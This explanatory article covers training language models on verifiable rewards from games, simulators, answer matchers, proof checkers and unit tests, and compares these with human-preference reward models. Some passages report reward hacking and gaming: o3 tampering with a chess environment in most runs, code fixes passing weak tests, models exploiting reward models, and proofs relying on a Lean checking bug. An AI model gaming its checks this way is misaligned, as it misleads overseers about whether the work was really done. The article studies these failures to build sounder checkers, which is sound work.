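# Using game outcomes and simulators to make training data for reasoning and planning

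## Games, simulators and rewards that can be checked

Language models first learn by predicting the next word across very large amounts of text. To improve their reasoning, developers often train them further on problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as sums with known results, code that has to pass tests, or games with a winner. The result of the check determines which of the models' outputs become more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call it the standard recipe for improving language models on reasoning tasks.

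Games and simulators suit this kind of training because they supply the answer along with the problem. The rules of chess determine who won, and a physics simulator computes where a thrown ball lands. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, which did not involve language models, Tesauro (1995) argued for using board games because expert play is very hard, yet a programmer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the result.

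A small game can introduce the vocabulary. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of seven, and whoever removes the last stone wins. A language model moves first, against a simple program that always makes a winning move when there is one. Before moving, the model writes that if it leaves four stones, it can take whatever remains after the opponent's turn. It takes three. The opponent takes two, the model writes another line and takes the last two, and the program that runs the rules records a win for the model.

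The *environment* is the game, including its rules and scoring. The *checker*, which many papers call a "verifier", is the part of the environment that decides who won or rejects an illegal move. The *reward* is the checker's verdict as a number, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *reasoning trace* is the text the model writes before its moves. An *attempt*, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one whole game, from the first written line to the verdict.

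The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, define a policy as a distribution over the actions available in a given state. A board-game program's actions are moves, and a language model's are tokens, the fragments of words it produces one at a time. A language model's policy therefore gives a probability to every possible text, including every possible way of reasoning about seven stones.

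The checker in this game does not evaluate the reasoning. If the model had justified the same moves by writing that three is a lucky number, it would still have received a 1. The reward also comes only after two moves and several sentences, and it does not indicate which of them led to the win. Tesauro's article uses the standard name for this difficulty, the temporal credit assignment problem.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

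One of the two common ways to change the policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example texts and trains the model to reproduce them. At each position in an example, training raises the probability of the token that comes next; formally, it minimises the sum of −log(probability) over the example's tokens. To teach the stone game this way, a person or program must first write examples of good play with good reasoning.

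Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no example answers. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a checker or from a model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

SFT is efficient and precise when good examples exist, but the examples also limit it. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argues in *DeepSeek-R1* that solutions written by people often leave out the parts a model most needs to learn, such as checking a step or going back to fix a mistake. A model that only imitates such solutions would have little chance to learn these habits. RL can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally, so if no attempt at the stone game ever wins, RL has no winning attempt to make more likely.

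### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 is more informative on a hard problem than on an easy one, where success is expected. RL methods therefore work with the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a *baseline*, the expected score. If the baseline doesn't depend on the particular attempt, subtracting it makes the training updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method in wide use, trains a second network to predict it. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its job is an awkward one: as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, a half-finished piece of reasoning is a poor guide to the final score when the model may revise it further down. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simpler method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem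 several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each attempt then gets the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Suppose the model plays the stone game eight times and wins twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each win gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each loss gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, apart from rounding. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula simplifies to √(wrong/correct) for a correct attempt and −√(correct/wrong) for a wrong one, where "correct" and "wrong" are the numbers of attempts of each kind.

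Training then applies that one advantage to every token of the attempt, raising the tokens' probabilities if it is positive and lowering them if it is negative. GRPO also clips the change to limit how far one step can move a probability, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

If the model wins all eight games, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if it loses all eight. (The standard deviation is zero too, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from such a group, however much computing the attempts cost. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result: for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem is the contrast between its correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by the group's standard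 deviation. For groups of eight this gives:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Multiplier on the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

An attempt gets the most weight when it is the only one that succeeds, but the problem as a whole affects training most when half the attempts succeed. So the best training problems are ones the model gets right about half the time, and which problems those are changes as the model improves.

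Unanimous groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail, are common. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, that is under 1% at a 50% success rate and 66% at a 5% success rate. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

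One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to keep sampling and discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, until the batch is full of mixed groups. This works but requires extra sampling. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), collecting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the success rate. That is three attempts at a 50% success rate, about ten at 10%, and about a hundred at 1%.

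The formula also doesn't account for how an attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question with four options and a group of sixteen attempts. Guessing should produce four correct answers, but if only one attempt is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, as if the model had worked the answer out. They propose a weighting that ignores how rare a success was. On a small model, it raised the average score over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2 with GRPO to 36.6. The DAPO method, which keeps GRPO's weighting, reached 36.3 in the same comparison, so we can't learn much from this experiment about how harmful lucky guesses are. Still, the signal is flawed because it rewards them. In the stone game, a player who picks at random makes the winning first move one time in three.

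### From backgammon to language models

Training on game results is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated the likely result of the game from each position. After every move, training shifted the earlier estimates towards the newer one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. In this way, the final result gradually influenced the estimates for positions from much earlier in the game.

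TD-Gammon started with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with fifty or sixty in a normal game. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions also received features of the position that Tesauro had designed by hand, so their strength didn't come from self-play alone. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

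TD-Gammon relied mostly on its trained evaluation of positions and looked only a move or two ahead, while chess programs relied more on searching enormous numbers of continuations. Anthony and colleagues combined the two approaches in *expert iteration*, a method they tested on the board game Hex. A slow search program, the expert, plays out thousands of possible continuations from a position and picks a strong move. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to predict the expert's choices. In each new round, the apprentice guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate.

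Search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Doubling the amount of unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. The paper compares search to slow, deliberate thought and the network to intuition. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, makes the same comparison but cautions that nobody knows how alike human and machine thinking are.

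DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero ran much the same cycle on Go at far greater scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe search as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes a policy and produces a better one. Their network learned to predict the move probabilities that the search produced and the eventual winner of the game. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

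In the same paper, the researchers trained an identical network on human games, and it predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one but played worse. They also tested a larger AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off, and its Elo rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. (A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four.) The network had learned a good deal from the search, but most of the final strength still depended on searching during play.

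AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules, which determine a score of −1, 0 or +1 for each finished game. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and eight of 100 against Elmo, the champion shogi program. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) groups AlphaZero with expert iteration and describes the exchange between network and search as a "cycle of mutual improvement". However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and none of them could explain a move in words.

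DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known demonstration that checked results alone could improve language models' reasoning. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a large model that had only learned to predict text, without first giving it any supervised examples of reasoning. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. A program gave credit for a correct answer and for following the format, but the reasoning was not graded. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps the model, which DeepSeek named R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check and revise its work.

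Little of this training involved games. The questions for the full R1 model came mainly from mathematics, programming and science. About 15,000 were logic problems, including generated puzzles such as the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random moves, R1-Zero began with a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this training let the model generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. R1-Zero also had no search program to act as an expert, so its only source of better solutions was variation among the model's own attempts.

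### Reward or filter

A checked result can enter training in two ways, and many systems use both. R1-Zero used it as a reward. At every step, the model made new attempts, the checker scored them, and training used the scores to update the model before its next attempts. Wrong attempts also affected training because they got a negative advantage.

The other way is to store the attempts and use their results to choose which ones to keep, or how to label them. For the eight stone games, a filter would keep the two wins as examples for SFT and delete the six losses. DeepSeek did this on a large scale for the full R1 model. It took a version partway through RL training, sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks and fine-tuned on the whole set.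 Rules couldn't check all of the reasoning answers, so some were kept because another language model judged them correct after comparing them with a reference solution.

AlphaGo Zero used the results of its games as labels. It stored every position from recent games with the eventual winner, and trained its network to predict the winner from each one. It included positions from the loser's side because they are as useful as the winner's for learning to tell winning positions from losing ones.

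People can inspect a stored dataset before training and use it to teach models other than the one that produced it, as DeepSeek did to pass R1's reasoning on to several smaller models. But the dataset only records what one version of one model could do. If that version never solved a problem, filtering for correct solutions leaves no examples of it, so the dataset becomes skewed towards problems the model could already solve.

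## Why a win is a clearer signal than a human preference

The program that runs the stone game can determine who won without human input, but no program can judge whether a summary is fair or advice is tactful. For tasks like these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's choices. People can't judge every attempt in a long training run, so developers use a *preference reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would choose.

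### From choices to scores

The developer samples two answers to a prompt from a language model and asks a person which is better. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developer trains the reward model to give each answer a single number, r. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number.

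The Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so training corrects confident mistakes the most. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the formula does not imply that human values really are a single number.

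Compressing judgements into one number loses a lot of information. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 75 choose A. The reward model's training loss is lowest when it scores A higher than the other answer by ln 3, or about 1.1. That gap would be the same if A were plainly better and a quarter of the judges were careless, or if all the judges were careful and a quarter of them had different tastes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also points out that the label doesn't show which quality of the answer decided the choice, so the reward model has to infer it from patterns across many pairs.

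### How often people agree

OpenAI researchers measured how often people preferred the same answer in several early RLHF projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four answers about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers on only 46% of summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers chose between two summaries and agreed with each other 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For more general instructions, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group.

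People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the noise comes from each judge's own inconsistency.

Annotators can disagree without making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each of 10,000 pairs. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and real differences in values among the causes, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some choices don't reflect any underlying preference. Agreement can also be high. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.27 for MultiPref,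 while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used specialist annotators for code, science and foreign languages, reports 0.89.

### What more judges can and can't fix

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce the noise in their preferences. If each judge is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. All three are right in 42% of cases (0.75³), and exactly two are right in another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). Under the same assumptions, larger panels are right even more often.

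Now suppose that one pair in ten misleads every judge, for example because the wrong answer is long and confident. Suppose also that each judge is right on 83% of the other pairs, with independent errors, which keeps their overall accuracy at 75%.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one pair in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% |
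| 5 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 95% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

The two situations would be hard to tell apart with three judges, but the difference is clear with nine. Adding more judges never raises accuracy above 90%, because they all choose the wrong option on the misleading pairs.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers were fallible too, which limited the possible gain. They agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If all errors were independent, those agreement rates would mean that labelers and researchers were each right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher about 79% of the time. The measured gain is therefore close to what we would expect if errors were independent. However, this test can't detect a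 bias that labelers and researchers share, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

One bias that human judges may share is a preference for agreement, which is a common explanation for flattering chatbots. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured it in three sets of human choices. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. Much of this was harmless, since agreeing with a user who is right is good. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community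 Alignment. The bias appears in some datasets, and it depends heavily on who judges and what the developer asks them to do.

A reward model can turn a mild human tendency into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. People and four reward models then judged pairs of answers. The added features correlated slightly negatively with the human choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' scores (+0.36). The reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers designed these pairs to expose bias, so the figure would be lower on ordinary answers. Retraining on examples that penalised the five features reduced the disagreement to 32.5%.

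The researchers traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The answers with lists may often have had better content, but a network trained only on the choices can learn to reward the list itself. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

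### Training hard against an imperfect score

A small bias in a reward model does little harm when the answers are ordinary. But RL moves the answers towards whatever scores well, including whatever scores well by mistake. The score then keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality with human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using both RL and best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score throughout.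 Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed

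best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

RL: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the optimised model is no better than the original. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence, like the one in GRPO, had the same effect as stopping early, because it halted the model at some point on the curve without raising the curve. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

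Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may give ever higher scores to absurdly long answers. They also show that if the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would never go down.

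*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work by hand. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the rare third answer has this feature, at a strength of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Without optimisation this hardly matters, because the worst answer appears one time in fifty and the reward ranks the other two correctly. Best-of-n sampling makes it matter:

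| Answers sampled | Average reward of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, and a network that never contradicted itself stood in for the human. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and the RL formula fits them too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that the danger comes from errors that favour particular behaviours. An error that adds the same amount to every answer leaves the ranking correct, so optimisation does no harm.

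Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra preference data helps. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. By the formula alone, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data. It fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, even when a third of the labels were reversed at random, though for the smallest reward models a plain log M fitted almost equally well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for the human judges, so these experiments don't test the effect of biases that real judges share.

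*Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a legal-reasoning model against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a pool of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

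### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without neural reward models for either final answers or intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons: the company had seen models exploit such reward models during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken more compute and complicated training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had already used rules "wherever possible" for V3 because they are harder to manipulate, and kept learned rewards for tasks such as creative writing.

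For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a learned reward for helpfulness. It trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, labelled by DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. V3 compared each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear preference and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Even so, when DeepSeek trained a model with this reward, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

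A reward model is reliable only near the answers it learned from, and training moves the policy's answers away from those. The rules of chess, by contrast, apply equally to positions that no one has ever seen. A program that checks outcomes can have faults, but it doesn't become less accurate just because the policy has changed.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same point with a thought experiment, which The Decoder reported in 2024. He imagined DeepMind training AlphaGo by asking people to compare Go positions and pick the ones they liked better. About 100,000 comparisons would have produced a reward model that predicted which positions people prefer, and AlphaGo would have learned to score well on it. Instead, DeepMind trained AlphaGo on who won, and it became stronger than any of the people who might have compared the positions.

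### What preferences offer that wins don't

A win is a clear signal, but it is a small one. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, one result carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. A rare success is very informative, but 99 of every 100 results are failures that anyone would have expected.

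The result may also come only at the end of a very long attempt. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts a single reward after hundreds of thousands of tokens with ordinary pretraining, where every token supplies a training signal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts that signal at roughly 3 bits per token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a game provides one at most. The comparison is rough because many of those 30,000 bits may have nothing to do with reasoning, but the gap is very large. The single bit also doesn't show which move mattered, a problem that rewards for intermediate steps are meant to address.

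An individual human choice is still no more informative than a win. Like a win, a choice between two answers yields at most one bit, and if the judge is right 75% of the time, it provides only 0.19 bits about which answer is better. A reward model has an advantage because it pools many choices and can then give every attempt a graded score. When every attempt in a group fails the check, a reward model would probably still score them differently, so training could continue, though perhaps in the wrong direction.

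Most of what people value has no automatic checker. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task where a reliable reward is hard to build. Even where a checker exists, the reward covers only what it checks. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since neither fault affected whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek addressed the mixing by rewarding the share of words in the right language, and accepted slightly worse performance.

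The final stage of R1's training shows how much preferences can add. R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, while its AIME mathematics score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Part of the ArenaHard gain could be due to style, because one language model's judgements had shaped the reward and another's determined the benchmark score, and both may have favoured the same style. But R1 also tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's January 2025 ranking, which is based on human votes and adjusts for length and formatting.

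### Who decides the comparison

It would be a mistake to conclude that the trouble lies in comparing pairs. Chess ratings also come from pairs. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between their ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with draws counting as half a win. A 200-point gap in Elo corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.15. Chatbot Arena borrowed Elo from chess to rank language models and later began to adopt Bradley–Terry itself. Its ratings measure how much voters like a model's answers, and chess ratings measure how often a player wins. The arithmetic is nearly the same, so the difference comes from who decides each comparison: a voter, or the rules of the game.

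This suggests training on a program's verdict when the program can reliably decide whether an attempt succeeded, and choosing problems the model sometimes solves so that the verdicts carry information. When only people can judge, it suggests training a reward model on choices from varied judges, keeping the policy close to its starting point, and stopping when fresh human judgements no longer improve, even if the reward model's score is still rising. Many tasks have both a checkable part and a matter of taste, such as a proof that should be correct and also readable. For these, training should start with the checker and add the preference score late and briefly, only to rank attempts that have passed the check, so that readability can't make up for a wrong answer.

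## Choosing a task and testing its checker

Checkers that all return a 1 or a 0 can establish quite different things about an attempt:

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | The moves were legal and this player won | Whether the moves were good or the opponent was weak |
| Answer matcher | The final answer agrees with the answer key | Whether the argument was sound and the key is right |
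| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement matches the intended problem |
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | What the program does on other inputs |
| Simulator | The answer agrees with the simulated outcome | Whether the simulation matches the real world |

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. In a *false pass*, it accepts a wrong attempt, and in a *false fail*, it rejects a correct one. Which is more common depends on the domain.

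### Games, answers and proofs

A game engine makes hardly any mistakes of either kind, provided the model can affect the game only by making moves. That condition failed in an experiment described in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026). The research group Palisade told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won by playing chess. A training program that used only the final result would have rewarded the tampering. The engine should therefore run where the model can't reach it and accept only moves from the model.

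Answer matchers often fail to recognise the same answer in different forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based matchers rejected 14% of correct mathematics answers on average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such matchers do accept are correct. On general science questions, the matchers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

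Most false fails come from differences in language, formatting and notation, according to *TinyV* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in that audit were correct, which doesn't mean that the matcher rejected 38.5% of all correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. In an audit by Xin that the survey summarises, four configurations of popular matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the key. One matcher accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

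Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. But someone first has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and the kernel can't check the translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Its programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checked certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

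Some of these faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. Other theorems had assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics. The counts don't give an error rate, because several of the collections are versions of one another.

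The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 let some proofs appear to pass without proper checking, and at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a patched version of Lean and the strictest available checking for any proof that earns a reward.

### Code and simulators

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes them as necessary but not sufficient, since a correct program must pass but a wrong one may also pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 bug fixes that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that four (1.85%) were wrong. It also reports a false-positive rate of 6.5% for a sample of 101 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems.

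In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined bug fixes that developers had used as training data because the fixes passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 fixes from the SWE-smith dataset, each alongside the correct fix. Where the results differed on a case that the bug report described, a language model judged whether the fix was wrong. It judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes wrong, compared with 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled these cases, and the SWE-smith rate rises to 10.5% if it includes every fix that either of two reviewing models called wrong.

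Some tests are much weaker than average. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found 26 tasks in its Verified subset whose original tests were insufficient. On those tasks, 92 of 584 accepted fixes (15.7%) were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents can pass 5.3% of all Verified tasks without fixing the reported problem. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard Verified tasks.

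Even without bugs, a physics simulator can also be wrong because it advances time in steps and because it leaves out some physics. Suppose a ball is thrown at 20 metres per second and 45 degrees. Without air resistance, the exact distance it travels is v²/g = 400/9.81, or 40.8 metres. A simple simulator advances the ball in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step. This keeps the ball in the air about one step too long, so the simulated distance is 42.2 metres. Halving the step roughly halves the error, so a developer can detect the problem by halving the step and checking whether the answer changes. This check can't detect the missing air resistance, which would make a real ball land closer.

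When no rule can check a result, developers sometimes use a language model. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the MATH-500 benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

### What random errors do

Let q be the true success rate, f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong attempt, and m the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct attempt earns a 1 with probability 1 − m, and a wrong one with probability f. The expected reward is therefore

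q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f = f + (1 − f − m)q

The first term, f, doesn't depend on how good the model is, so subtracting a baseline removes it. That leaves the true success rate multiplied by 1 − f − m. If f is 2% and m is 10%, the multiplier is 0.88, so the signal is slightly weaker but still in the right direction. The signal disappears when f + m reaches 1, and above that wrong attempts receive more reward on average than correct ones.

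In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same threshold for GRPO, then trained a small model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at random. Accuracy rose when the multiplier was positive and fell when it was negative. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a multiplier of only 0.2. Their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when rewards were correct.

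In the same experiments, the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Slower learning can also leave a worse model at the end, because training budgets are limited.

Random errors do more harm when the developer stores accepted attempts as examples. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

(1 − q)f / (f + (1 − f − m)q)

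With f at 2% and m at 10%, a thousand attempts give:

| True success rate | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 20% | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 50% | 450 | 10 | 2% |

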